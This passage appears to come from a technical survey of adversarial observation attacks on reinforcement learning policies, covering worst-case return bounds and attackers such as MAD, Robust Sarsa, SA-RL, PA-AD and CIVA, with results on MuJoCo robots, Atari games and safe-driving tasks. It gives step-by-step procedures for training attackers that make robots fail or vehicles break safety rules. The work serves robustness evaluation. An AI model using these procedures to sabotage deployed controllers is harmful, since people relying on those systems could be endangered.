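A much better bound comes from counting the chance of a changed action only once. At each step, we can pair the attacked policy's random choice with the clean policy's so that the two actions agree with probability at least 1−δ. After t+1 choices, the two episodes are still identical with probability at least (1−δ)^(t+1). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can cost the policy at most 1 at each step after they part. Adding up the discounted losses gives:

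loss ≤ Σₜ γᵗ[1 − (1−δ)^(t+1)] = δ / [(1−γ)(1−γ(1−δ))].

When δ is 0 the loss is 0, which is the unchanged-action argument again.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derived a bound of this form for the error in a predicted return when the model of the environment is wrong. Their proof compares only the transition probabilities between states and the average reward in each state under the policy, so it also applies when an attacker causes the difference. Older proofs add δ at every step to the probability that the two trajectories have diverged, and after enough steps the total exceeds 1. The table compares the two bounds on the loss, using Theorem 5's published constant.

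| δ | Theorem 5, γ = 0.9 (highest return 10) | Tighter bound, γ = 0.9 | Theorem 5, γ = 0.99 (highest return 100) | Tighter bound, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.18 | 0.10 | 19.8 | 9.1 |
| 1% | 1.82 | 0.92 | no information | 50.3 |
| 5% | 9.10 | 3.45 | no information | 84.0 |
| 10% | no information | 5.26 | no information | 91.7 |
| 50% | no information | 9.09 | no information | 99.0 |

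No bound based only on δ, γ and the range of rewards can be tighter. Lobel and Parr prove this with a two-state example, and a similar one works for attacks. Action a gives a reward of 1 and stays in the same state, while action b gives 0 and leads to a state where every reward is 0. If the false reading makes the policy choose b with probability δ, the loss equals the bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites their result as a reason to look for improvements somewhere other than in a closer analysis of such gaps.

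The tighter bound is still far below the exact worst-case return in environments where attacks do less damage. For the policy in the previous section that plays a or b with equal probability on seeing Y, δ is 50% and the bound puts the worst-case return at 0.91 or more. The exact value is 1.73 if b leads to Z and 9.5 if b leads back to X, and an analyst with only the policy has to allow for both.

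A tighter bound requires information about the environment. Clean episodes provide some of it by showing which states the clean policy visits, and the bound from Achiam and colleagues uses the average distance over those states instead of the largest distance anywhere. Suppose an attacker can move the action probabilities by 50% in states that take up 1% of the discounted time, and not at all elsewhere. The average distance is then 0.5%. At γ = 0.9 with rewards between 0 and 1, the corrected constant of 200 limits the loss to 1. Using the largest distance would raise that limit to 100, ten times the highest possible return.

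*On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) proves that the standard bounds become useless for long horizons, as γ approaches 1, even when the return is rescaled to an average per step. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) offers bounds that avoid this problem, but they must depend on some further property of the environment, such as how soon it recovers from a wrong action. The environment in the two-state example above never recovers, and for any δ above zero, the share of the return lost approaches 100% as γ approaches 1.

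A single fact about the dynamics may not improve a bound by much. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) bounds the extra safety cost that an attacker can cause, using p, the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. With γ = 0.9, a cost of at most 1 per step, and action probabilities that the attacker can move by 1%, the bound is 2.72 when p is 1 and 2.45 when p is 0. But if p is 0, no action ever leads to an unsafe state, so the true cost is zero. The bound is still 2.45 because the formula uses the dynamics for only one step and assumes the worst case for every later step.

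Other bounds describe how strongly the environment reacts to actions. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) notes that its total-variation bound hides the effect of the transitions, and adds a second bound that shows this effect by measuring how far apart the resulting states are. Chen and colleagues bound how much an attack can shift the states that a policy visits. Their bound is proportional to the size of the perturbation, to how sharply the policy responds to its readings, and to how sharply the next-state probabilities respond to the action. It is correctly zero when actions have no effect on the next state. The last factor has to come from the environment, and Chen and colleagues warn that it often has no finite value in continuous control. For example, when a walking robot's foot is about to touch the ground, a tiny change in torque can decide whether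 it makes contact.

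## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning in robot simulators and Atari games

Nobody can write out the transition probabilities of a simulated robot or an Atari game as a table, but an attacker who has the simulator can run episodes in it. With enough episodes, a reinforcement learning algorithm can learn which false readings lower the return, just as the policy learned which actions raise it. Earlier attacks mostly chose each false reading with a formula that covers only the current step, which can miss the worst case even in an environment with three states.

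### One-step attacks and what they miss

Suppose that in the three-state example, action b gives a reward of 1.2 instead of 0.9 before it leads to Z, where every reward is 0. The clean return is still 10, because the policy plays a whenever it sees X. An attacker that minimises the reward at each step always shows the true reading, because that gives a reward of 1 and the false reading gives 1.2, so the return stays at 10. The optimal attacker shows Y at the first step. The policy then plays b, receives 1.2 and gets no reward afterwards, so its return is 1.2.

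The usual one-step attacks on robots use other scores in place of the immediate reward. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced, shows the policy the permitted reading that changes its action most. The difference is at its minimum of zero at the true reading, so the gradient there is also zero, and a gradient search needs added random noise to move away from that point. The attack ignores where the new action leads. For example, if b gave a reward of 1.2 and led back to X, changing a to b at every step would raise the return from 10 to 12.

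The critic attack uses a critic, a network that estimates future reward, and alters the reading in small steps until the policy picks an action with a low estimated return. Zhang and colleagues found that the published formula mistakenly scored the action as if the false state were the true one, and the attack worked better after they corrected it. PPO's critic scores states, not individual actions, so the attack shows the permitted reading with the lowest score when it targets a policy trained with PPO. That score measures how bad it would be to actually be in the false state, not how much harm the false reading causes. For example, a car that reads a position at the edge of a cliff will probably brake, which does little harm on an open road.

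Robust Sarsa, the strongest single attack in the 2020 tests on Hopper, trains a new critic to score actions, using episodes of the finished policy. Sarsa is a standard algorithm named after the five items it learns from: state, action, reward, next state and next action. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the score from changing sharply when the action changes slightly. Without the penalty, the attack tends to find actions that the critic wrongly scores as bad.

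Even with a perfect critic, this kind of attack can miss the worst case, because the scores are calculated as if the policy acts on true readings from the next step onwards. Qiaoben and colleagues call this the pessimistic assumption, since it underrates what the attacker can do later. Adding a state W to the example shows the effect. In X, action b now gives a reward of 1.1 and leads to W. In W, the policy's usual action gives a reward of 1 and leads back to X, but a false reading there triggers an action that gives 0 and leads to Z. Without further attacks, W is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so playing b in X is worth 1.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.1. Playing a is worth only 10, so the attacker shows the true reading in X. The agent therefore never reaches W, and the return stays at 10, whereas two false readings in a row would have reduced it to 1.1.

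The attacker can fix this by estimating the scores again with the attack switched on. The attacker already finds the harmful reading in W in the first round, so in the second round W is worth 0 and playing b in X is worth only 1.1. The attacker then finds the first false reading too. Repeating this until nothing changes is policy iteration on the attacker's MDP, and in a finite environment with exact scores it ends at the optimal attacker. Reinforcement learning applies the same idea with estimates from sampled episodes.

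### Learning the perturbation directly

Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network as the attacker, a method that later papers call SA-RL. The training goes as follows:

1. The attacker's network takes in the true state s and outputs a perturbation Δ, which is a list of numbers to add to the readings. It samples Δ with some randomness, so that training covers many variations.
2. The program moves s + Δ to the nearest point in B(s). If the budget limits each reading separately, this is simple clipping. With ε = 0.05, a true reading of 0.40 and a Δ of 0.12 give a false reading of 0.45.
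3. The policy receives the false reading ŝ and picks an action from π(·|ŝ).
4. The simulator carries out that action from the true state s, and returns the reward r and the next state s'.
5. The program stores s, Δ, −r and s', and the process continues from s'.
6. After a batch of steps, PPO adjusts the attacker's network so that perturbations followed by low returns become more likely. Then the next batch starts.

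PPO evaluates each perturbation by the immediate reward and the discounted rewards that follow. An attacker trained this way can therefore learn to let the policy earn a reward of 1.2 now if doing so leads to rewards of zero later.

This procedure uses the dynamics only through the s' that the simulator returns in step 4, so it needs no formula for them. The network outputs a perturbation instead of a complete false reading because B(s) is usually a small region around s, and most complete readings would fall outside it. When the policy has a memory, Zhang and colleagues also give the attacker's network one.

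Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah (a flat two-legged runner) and the four-legged Ant. All four earn reward mainly for moving forward. Reinforcement learning depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, so they trained 100 to 200 attackers against each policy and reported the strongest. For Robust Sarsa, they reported the strongest of 30 critics. The table shows average returns over 50 episodes for ordinary PPO policies.

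| Robot | Budget ε | Clean | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |

SA-RL gave the lowest return on all four robots. On Hopper and Walker2d, the return was only modestly lower than under Robust Sarsa. On HalfCheetah and Ant, Robust Sarsa made the robots stop moving, which left a small positive return, whereas SA-RL made them run backwards. Making a robot run backwards takes a long series of coordinated false readings, but Robust Sarsa's critic scores each action as if the attack were about to end.

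SA-RL also lowered returns more than Robust Sarsa did when the policy had some protection against attacks. SA-PPO, the robot version of the SA-DQN method, penalises a policy during training for changing its action under small perturbations of its observations. An SA-PPO policy for Ant had a return of 4,292 without an attack, 3,412 under Robust Sarsa and 2,511 under SA-RL.

### PA-AD, a director and an actor

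An SA-RL attacker must learn how to change every number in the observation, of which there are 111 for Ant and 7,056 for an Atari screen. Much of what it has to learn, such as which pixel changes make the policy's network choose "left", concerns only that network. Anyone with the network's weights can compute this from its gradients without running an episode.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* therefore splits the attack between a director and an actor, in a method called PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director). The director is a network trained by reinforcement learning to choose which direction to push the policy's action probabilities. The actor, which is not trained, uses the policy's gradients to search for the permitted observation that pushes the probabilities furthest in that direction. The policy then acts on this observation, and the director receives the negative of the policy's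 reward.

For example, a policy might steer left with probability 0.7, go straight with probability 0.2 and steer right with probability 0.1. The director outputs a direction that lowers the probability of left and raises the probability of right. One permitted image changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and another changes them to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The actor shows the policy the second image because it shifts the probabilities further in the director's direction.

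A theorem in the paper shows that an attacker can do the most damage while always pushing as far as possible, so it never needs a partial push. Each attack rule in effect turns the original policy into a different one. The outermost boundary of the set of these attacked policies consists of the policies that the attacker cannot push further from the original in any state without changing direction. The theorem states that at least one of the most damaging attacked policies lies on this boundary.

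The proof relies on an earlier result by Dadashi and colleagues about changing a policy in one state at a time. Let α measure how far the action probabilities in that state have moved in a straight line from their original values. Let g be the expected discounted reward between one visit to that state and the next, and let h be the expected discount at the next visit. The value of the state satisfies V = g + hV, so V = g/(1−h). Both g and h are averages over the policy's actions, so they change linearly with α. V is therefore a ratio of two linear functions, and its denominator stays above zero because h is at most γ, which is less than 1. Such a ratio always rises, always falls or stays constant as α increases. The values of the other states move in the same direction or do not change, because the policy change affects them only if the agent reaches this state.

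A whole push therefore lowers the return further if half a push lowers it, and makes no difference if half a push makes none. This means we can start from any optimal attack and push outwards to the boundary in one state after another without raising the return. In the original three-state example, the return falls from 10 to 1.73 to 0.9 as the false reading raises the policy's probability of playing b from 0 to 0.5 to 1.

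The theorem does not give the right direction, and pushing all the way in a wrong one can raise the return as much as possible. According to the paper, the effect of a changed observation depends on both the network and the dynamics, while the effect of a changed action probability depends only on the environment. The actor can therefore compute its part from the network's weights alone, but the director has to learn from episodes.

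If the policy is deterministic and has a fixed list of actions, the director picks one, and the actor searches for an observation that makes the policy choose it. For robots, the director picks a set of motor torques, and the actor searches for an observation that brings the policy's output as close to them as possible. A second theorem states that an optimal director produces an optimal attack if the actor always finds the best observation. In practice, the actor is a gradient search that may miss the best observation, and the director is a neural network that may not be fully trained.

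### Results on Atari games and robots

PA-AD suits images because its director has few options. In an Atari game, it picks one of at most 18 actions, whereas an SA-RL attacker must output thousands of pixel changes. The director still receives the whole screen as input, but learning to choose among a few options usually requires far fewer episodes.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* trained both kinds of attacker for the same number of steps against DQN policies in seven games and tested each over 1,000 episodes. Pixel brightness ranges from 0 to 1. The one-step column shows the lowest average return among four attacks, including MAD and a critic attack.

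| Game | Budget ε | Clean | Best one-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 26 | 202 | 0 |

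Random noise left the scores at 21 in Pong and 44,725 in RoadRunner, and SA-RL did about as much damage. Its training had not converged, and even the one-step attacks lowered scores much more. PA-AD gave the lowest average score in every game, although its lead in Seaquest was negligible. In Pong, RoadRunner and Tutankham it reached the lowest score the game allows, so the worst-case return is known exactly for these policies and budgets. PA-AD also gave the lowest average in all six tests against policies trained with another algorithm, A2C, though it lowered the Pong score only to −13.

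These budgets are very small. One brightness level is about 0.0039, so the Pong attacker changes each pixel by at most a twentieth of a level. Rounding the image to whole levels would erase every change in the table. The attacks therefore require access to the numbers that enter the network, and an attacker who can only alter what the screen displays would need a larger budget. A larger budget can't improve a policy's worst case, so these policies would do at least as badly in the worst case against an attacker who could move every pixel by up to a full level in either direction.

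The results on robots are less one-sided. Against the same four PPO policies and with the same budgets, PA-AD lowered the return to 160 on Hopper, 804 on Walker2d and −2,580 on Ant, all below the SA-RL results. On HalfCheetah it lowered the return only to −356, while SA-RL had reached −660. PA-AD's lead over SA-RL is largest on Ant, whose observations contain by far the most readings, as one would expect if SA-RL struggles with large observations. PA-AD also had the advantage of using the policy's weights.

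### Two other ways of planning an attack

Qiaoben and colleagues also split the attack into two stages, but they train without the attacked policy. In the first stage, they train a separate "deceptive" policy, which can choose any action, to earn the lowest return it can in the environment. In the second, they compute at each step the permitted observation that brings the attacked policy's action probabilities closest to the deceptive policy's. Only the first stage involves learning from the environment, so the same deceptive policy can be used against any policy for the same task. Training it is also fairly quick, taking 1 million steps for Atari games, compared with 10 or 40 million for the attacked policies.

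They tested this on the robot policies that Zhang and colleagues (2021) had released. It lowered the return on Hopper to 112, compared with 637 for SA-RL, and on Ant to −841, compared with −493 for SA-RL in their tests. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL did more damage, lowering the return to −658, while their attack lowered it to −315. Their result for Walker2d, −30, is not comparable with the others because they used a budget of 0.15 instead of 0.05.

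The method's weakness is that the attacked policy may be unable to copy the worst actions. At a junction, the deceptive policy might turn into oncoming traffic, while the permitted readings can only make the attacked policy brake or drift onto the verge. The second stage chooses whichever of these two is more like the turn, even if the other would do more damage. Qiaoben and colleagues prove an upper limit on the return under their attack, but the limit rises as the attacked policy matches the deceptive one less closely.

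STAR, a more recent attacker, is described in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025). It uses the policy's gradient to choose whether to raise or lower each reading, and a trained network to choose how much of the permitted change to use on each. The training objective combines the negated reward with terms meant to make the robot visit a wider range of states.

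STAR cut the average reward per step by 33.9% for Aliengo and 45.4% for ANYmal, two simulated four-legged robots with 12 joints each. The best one-step gradient attack cut it by 28.4% and 38.2%. The comparison did not include SA-RL or PA-AD, so it doesn't show whether STAR is stronger than those attacks. Average reward per step also leaves out part of the damage, because an episode ends when the robot falls and the average doesn't count the reward the robot would have earned in the remaining steps.

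STAR's theory adds little to these results. The paper derives a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for a successful attack, both in terms of a quantity δ, which it defines as the sum of the changes in all the action probabilities. Probabilities sum to one, so these changes cancel and δ is always zero. Every attack therefore meets the necessary condition, and an attack can meet the sufficient condition only if it leaves the policy's behaviour unchanged.

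### Why these results are only upper bounds

As with any attack, the return under a trained attacker is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, because training cannot rule out a stronger attacker.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) give direct evidence that their "optimal" SA-RL attackers are not optimal. They tested 28 policies, and for five of these Robust Sarsa lowered the return further than the strongest SA-RL attacker did. Returns vary so much between episodes that chance could explain four of the five gaps, including the one for a Walker2d policy with memory, where the return was 1,259 under Robust Sarsa and 1,523 under SA-RL. The clearest case is another Walker2d policy, trained to resist attacks, which averaged 3,239 under Robust Sarsa and 3,663 under SA-RL, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors.

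Later attackers lowered returns much further. An SA-PPO policy for Walker2d had a clean return of 4,487, which the strongest SA-RL attacker lowered to 2,908 and PA-AD lowered to 1,042 with the same budget. The two papers very probably tested the same policy, since they give identical figures for clean episodes and several other attacks. The SA-PPO policy for Ant had a return of 2,511 under SA-RL and −1,296 under PA-AD. The SA-RL figures, from 2021, therefore overstated the worst-case return by more than 1,800 points on Walker2d and 3,800 on Ant. PA-AD is not always the stronger attacker. A Hopper policy trained against PA-AD attackers averaged 2,521 under PA-AD but 1,529 under SA-RL.

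An even earlier apparent counterexample, in the 2020 paper, doesn't yet prove anything about SA-RL because the two papers' results may not be comparable. The 2020 paper reports that an attack combining Robust Sarsa and MAD lowered the return of an SA-PPO policy for Walker2d to 2,076, well below the 2,908 that SA-RL reached a year later. The clean returns and their standard deviations agree to the nearest point across the two papers, which suggests the same policy. However, the return under random noise was 4,475 in the first paper and 4,867 in the second, a difference far too large to be sampling error. Robust Sarsa alone lowered the return to 2,168 in the first paper but only to 3,808 in the second. Zhang and colleagues (2021) also describe training SA-PPO policies of their own. Either the policies are different or the attacks ran differently, and someone would have to run both attacks on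 one copy of the policy to find out which.

Choosing the strongest of many attackers can also make a reported figure too low. Suppose 200 attackers are equally strong and an analyst tests each one over 50 episodes. Some will look stronger by chance, and the lowest of the 200 averages will probably be two to three standard errors below the true value. For the SA-PPO policy on Walker2d, the standard error is about 160 points, so this effect could lower the reported average by as much as 440 points. Running the chosen attacker again on fresh episodes removes the bias. Without that check, the reported average might be slightly below the worst-case return, even though it is supposed to be an upper bound on it.

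### When the attacker never finds the damage

Training can also fail because the attacker never encounters the harm it could do. Suppose a car passes 20 junctions, and at each one the attacker can choose a reading that makes the policy take the correct turn or one that makes it take the wrong turn. Twenty wrong turns in a row lead into a quarry, which lowers the return by 1,000. A single correct turn brings the car back to the main road, where no permitted reading can mislead the policy, and the return is the same as in an episode without an attack.

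An untrained attacker that picks readings at random has a 1/2²⁰ chance of reaching the quarry in each episode, or about one in a million. Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained most of their ordinary robot policies for 2 million steps. An attacker trained for that long, in episodes of 1,000 steps, would get 2,000 attempts and have about a 0.2% chance of ever reaching the quarry. Until it does, every episode gives the same return, so PPO has nothing to learn from. The analyst would see that the attacker does no damage and might conclude that the policy is safe.

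Small rewards along the way can make this worse. If each wrong turn gave the policy slightly more reward than the right one, PPO would train the attacker to avoid wrong turns. Once the probability of a wrong turn had dropped from 50% to 40%, the chance of reaching the quarry would be about one in 91 million per episode. The MuJoCo robots are easier to attack in this respect, because their reward depends on their speed at every step. A false reading that slows the robot slightly increases the attacker's reward, and training can build on it gradually until the robot runs backwards.

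An attacker that records which readings it has tried at each junction, instead of choosing at random, needs at most 21 episodes. In each episode, it repeats the readings that have worked so far and then tries a new one. Each junction can cause at most one failed episode, because after a failure only the other reading is left. This method requires the attacker to recognise a junction when the car returns to it. A robot with continuous readings almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the attacker would have to judge which states are similar enough to treat as the same.

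An analyst who can put the simulator into any state can start the car at the last junction instead of searching for a route to the quarry. Trying both readings there immediately reveals the crash, and working backwards gives the rest of the attack. In a finite environment, this access also guarantees a limit on the number of samples needed.

To obtain it, the analyst samples the next state m times for each of the N combinations of a state and an action, and uses the observed frequencies as estimates of p(s'|s,a). The analyst then solves the attacker's MDP with these estimates. Suppose rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, and the policy's action probabilities are known too. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of random samples is likely to stray from its expected value. Together with the contraction argument for the Bellman equation, it implies that with probability at least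 1−η, the estimated worst-case return from every state is within

γ/(1−γ)² · √(ln(2N/η) / 2m)

of the true one. The inequality supplies one factor of 1/(1−γ), because returns can be as large as that. The other arises because an error at one step carries over into the values of all the states before it.

A grid with 100 cells and five actions has N = 500 combinations of cell and action. With γ = 0.9, returns lie between 0 and 10. By the formula above, estimating the worst case to within 1 point with 95% confidence takes about 40,000 samples per combination, or 20 million in total. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013) proved a sharper result for finite MDPs. A total number of samples proportional to N·ln(N/η)/((1−γ)³e²) is enough to estimate optimal values to within an error e, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The simple formula has (1−γ)⁴ in place of (1−γ)³.

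This estimate bounds the worst case from above and below, whereas a trained attacker's result bounds it from only one side. The analyst could overlook an attack only if the estimated probabilities were wrong. However, the number of samples needed grows with N, which makes the guarantee impractical for the Atari games in the table above.

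## Attackers built from recordings or a learned world model

SA-RL and PA-AD train by running the attacked policy in its environment, often for millions of steps. Someone who wants to attack another company's robot usually can't do that. But they may have recordings of the robot working normally. They can use these to build a model of the environment, plan the attack on the model, and then try it on the real robot without practicing on it first.

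In the three-state example, the policy takes only action a in state X during clean episodes, so a model fitted to those episodes has no data on what b does there. If the model predicts that b does the same as a, the false reading Y looks harmless and the attacker never shows it. The policy then earns its full return of 10, although the worst-case return is 0.9. If the model instead predicts that b gives no reward and leads to Z, the attacker shows Y at every opportunity and expects a return of 0. The policy actually earns 0.9, or 9 in the altered environment where b leads back to X.

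The measured returns of 0.9 and 9 are valid upper bounds on the worst case, however the attacker chose its readings, because a permitted attacker produced them in the real environment. The failed attack gives an upper bound of 10, which the clean episodes had already established. The predicted return of 0 does not bound anything in the real environment.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how Ha and Schmidhuber ran into the same problem when they trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of the game Doom. The controller scored highly by making incoming fireballs disappear, which the real game doesn't allow. An attacker that plans inside a learned model can exploit the model's errors in the same way, so an analyst has to measure the damage in the real environment.

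### An attack learned from 20 safe episodes

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attack policies trained to earn reward while keeping a safety cost low. In their simulated tasks, the cost is the number of steps at which the vehicle breaks a rule, such as a speed limit. The attacker cannot see the policy's weights or try out readings on it beforehand. It has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour, from which it builds three models:

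- The dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action.
- The danger score is low for observations like those in the recordings and high for observations that a separate learner reaches while practising the task. It doesn't use any true safety labels.
- The surrogate policy is that learner after training, and stands in for the real policy.

At each step, the attacker searches for a permitted reading that makes the surrogate choose a dangerous action. It judges the danger by passing the true observation and the surrogate's action to the dynamics model and scoring the predicted next observation. It then shows the reading to the real policy, which may react differently from the surrogate. Because it searches only one step ahead, the attacker can miss harm that takes several false readings to cause.

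The attacker needs more than recordings, because the learner practises for 12,000 steps in a matching environment and receives the task's rewards. The attacker has sampled episodes, but none with the policy it will attack.

Four of the five simulated tasks involve a car or a drone that must either circle within a boundary or travel along a corridor below a speed limit, for up to 300 steps. The fifth uses MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with a speed limit of 10 km/h. At the largest budget in the main comparison, the average number of unsafe steps per episode rose from 0.1 to 257 in the car corridor task (CarRun) and from 0 to 256 in the drone corridor task (DroneRun). It rose from 1.1 to 125 in CarCircle, from 0.2 to 55 in DroneCircle, and from 0.01 to 12 in MetaDrive. These averages are lower bounds on the worst-case number of unsafe steps, since a stronger attacker could cause more.

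A high cost does not imply a low return. As the budget in DroneRun grew, the average cost under attack rose from 9 to 256, but the return also rose, from 829 to 964. The larger budgets would have seemed less harmful if only the return had been recorded.

The attack caused more unsafe steps than random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and budget, and fewer in the other three. In seven of those 12, it also caused more unsafe steps than either of two attacks that use the policy's own critics. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps when the attacker can change each reading by up to 0.10. In the last column, the attacker uses the real policy's gradients instead of the surrogate's.

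| Task | Random noise | Attack with the surrogate | Attack with the real policy's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 39 | 97 | 101 |
| CarRun | 34 | 59 | 70 |
| DroneCircle | 12 | 43 | 69 |
| DroneRun | 129 | 66 | 267 |

In CarCircle, attacking with the surrogate worked almost as well as attacking with the real policy. In DroneRun, the surrogate attack caused about a quarter as many unsafe steps as the attack with the real gradients, and half as many as random noise. An analyst who ran only the surrogate attack in DroneRun would have greatly underestimated the danger.

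### Weak results from imperfect models

Changing the recordings can turn a failed attack into a successful one. Fan and colleagues attacked two CarRun policies using recordings of the policies themselves, and the attacks caused an average of 4.9 unsafe steps for one policy and 0.0 for the other. When they attacked the same policies with the same budget but used recordings of a different policy for the same task, the averages rose to 102.4 and 129.8. They attribute the initial failures to the danger score, which is hard to learn in CarRun because violations are rare.

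In DroneCircle, the attack caused 55 unsafe steps with a budget of 0.05 but only 43 with a budget of 0.10. The number fell because the attack ended more episodes early, and an episode that has ended adds no more unsafe steps. At a budget of 0.20, 94% of episodes ended early. The worst-case number of unsafe steps cannot fall as the budget grows, so it is at least 55 for both budgets, allowing for sampling error.

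Less accurate models can produce stronger attacks. When Fan and colleagues added noise or random behaviour to the recordings, the errors of the dynamics model and the surrogate grew up to 100-fold. Yet at the two smaller budgets in DroneRun, the attack caused between 2.4 and 25 times as many unsafe steps as it had with the original recordings. One possible reason is that some of the altered recordings contain actions the safe policy would never take, which would show the attacker what those actions do.

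### Planning through learned dynamics

By their own account, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built the first attack on a deep reinforcement learning policy that plans ahead. Their "enchanting attack" tries to lead an Atari policy to a chosen state. The attacker trains a network to predict future video frames from the current frame and a list of actions, and then works as follows:

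1. It samples 2,000 action sequences and predicts the final frame for each.
2. It keeps the 400 sequences whose final frames are closest to the target, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats the process.
3. It alters the current frame so that the policy takes the first action of the best sequence.
4. It receives the next real frame from the game and plans again from there.

Replanning from real frames stops the model's errors from building up over the whole attack. Steps 1 and 2 assume that the attacker can make the policy take any action, and step 3 uses the policy's network to find a frame that makes it take the planned one. In three of the five games, the attack reached more than 70% of targets up to about 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where enemies appear at random and the video model was less accurate. An attacker with a better model may be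 able to mislead the policies in these two games just as easily as in the other three.

The targets were randomly chosen reachable states, not states with low returns, so the success rates do not bound the worst-case return. To get a bound, the attacker would have to aim for harmful states and measure the rewards the policy earns. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (Weng et al., 2020) attacked performance directly, using learned dynamics for simulated robots such as Walker and Humanoid. It reported much more damage than from attacks without a dynamics model, but it predates SA-RL.

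An attacker can plan a strong attack with only a rough model of the dynamics. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (2022) uses a learned dynamics model to plan attacks on cooperating policies, such as several that jointly control one Ant robot. On Ant, a model trained for one pass over 200,000 samples produced about as strong an attack as one trained for 100 passes over a million. The samples came from a policy acting at random, so unlike recordings of a finished policy, they covered many actions that the attacked policies would normally avoid.

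### CIVA and agents with a world model

Some agents learn a model of their environment, called a world model, during training. One such agent, DreamerV3, keeps a running summary of the image frames it has seen and chooses its actions from that summary, so a single false frame may have little effect.

*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks DreamerV3 using clean episodes and full access to the agent's policy, critic and their gradients. The world model belongs to the attacked agent, and the attacker does not use it to plan. Before the attack, CIVA takes 600 frames from a clean episode and searches for pixel changes that lower the critic's estimate of future reward. Each frame has 12,288 numbers, but these changes have much in common, so CIVA condenses them into 32 patterns. During the attack, it only chooses how much of each pattern to add to the current frame. It also averages each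 choice with earlier ones, so that the disturbance changes slowly and builds up in the agent's summary.

Wang and colleagues compared CIVA with five other attacks, allowing each to change every pixel by up to 24 of the 255 brightness levels. The table shows average returns for CIVA and three of the others. UAP-RL adds the same pattern to every frame. Crafter is a survival game that rewards achievements.

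| Task | Clean | MAD | UAP-RL | PA-AD | CIVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 952 | 935 | 731 | 787 | 704 |
| Pong | 21 | 7 | 18 | 17 | 3 |
| Crafter | 10.1 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

CIVA did more damage than PA-AD in all three tasks, even though PA-AD trains against the policy and CIVA does not. But this comparison is weak evidence against training. Wang and colleagues describe PA-AD as a network that outputs the pixel changes itself, with no director or actor. That is essentially SA-RL, whose training did not converge in the earlier Atari tests. The CIVA paper does not give a training length for its version of PA-AD. The original PA-AD lowered a DQN policy's Pong score to −21 with a budget about 470 times smaller, though DreamerV3 may be harder to attack.

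The averages come from only five episodes per attack and have no error bars. All six attacks on Pong have whole-number averages, which would be very unlikely if scores varied between games. The five games may have been nearly identical, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single game.

CIVA's result is still a valid upper bound on the worst case, within sampling error. A variant without the averaging over time lowered the Walker return slightly further, to 697. Another variant, which used the world model's prediction of the next reward instead of the critic's estimate, lowered the return only to 906. Wang and colleagues explain that changing the predicted next reward has little effect on the long-term return.

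*Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) attacks an agent that plans with its world model. In a navigation task with two rooms, changing each camera pixel by up to four brightness levels lowered the success rate from 86.0% to 46.4%. Random noise up to twice as large had no effect.

### What practice against the policy adds

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on practice, because it tests ordinary robot policies under several attacks with equal budgets. The third column of the table gives the lowest average return under random noise, a critic attack, MAD or Robust Sarsa, and the last column gives the lower of the returns under SA-RL and PA-AD.

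| Robot | Clean | Best attack without practice | Best attacker trained against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 756 | 79 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 1,062 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 918 | −213 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,097 | −3,107 |

Practice made a large difference on every robot. Robust Sarsa also learns from episodes of the finished policy, but only from clean ones. Practice does not guarantee a stronger attack, since PA-AD lowered the Hopper return only to 823, a smaller drop than Robust Sarsa caused.

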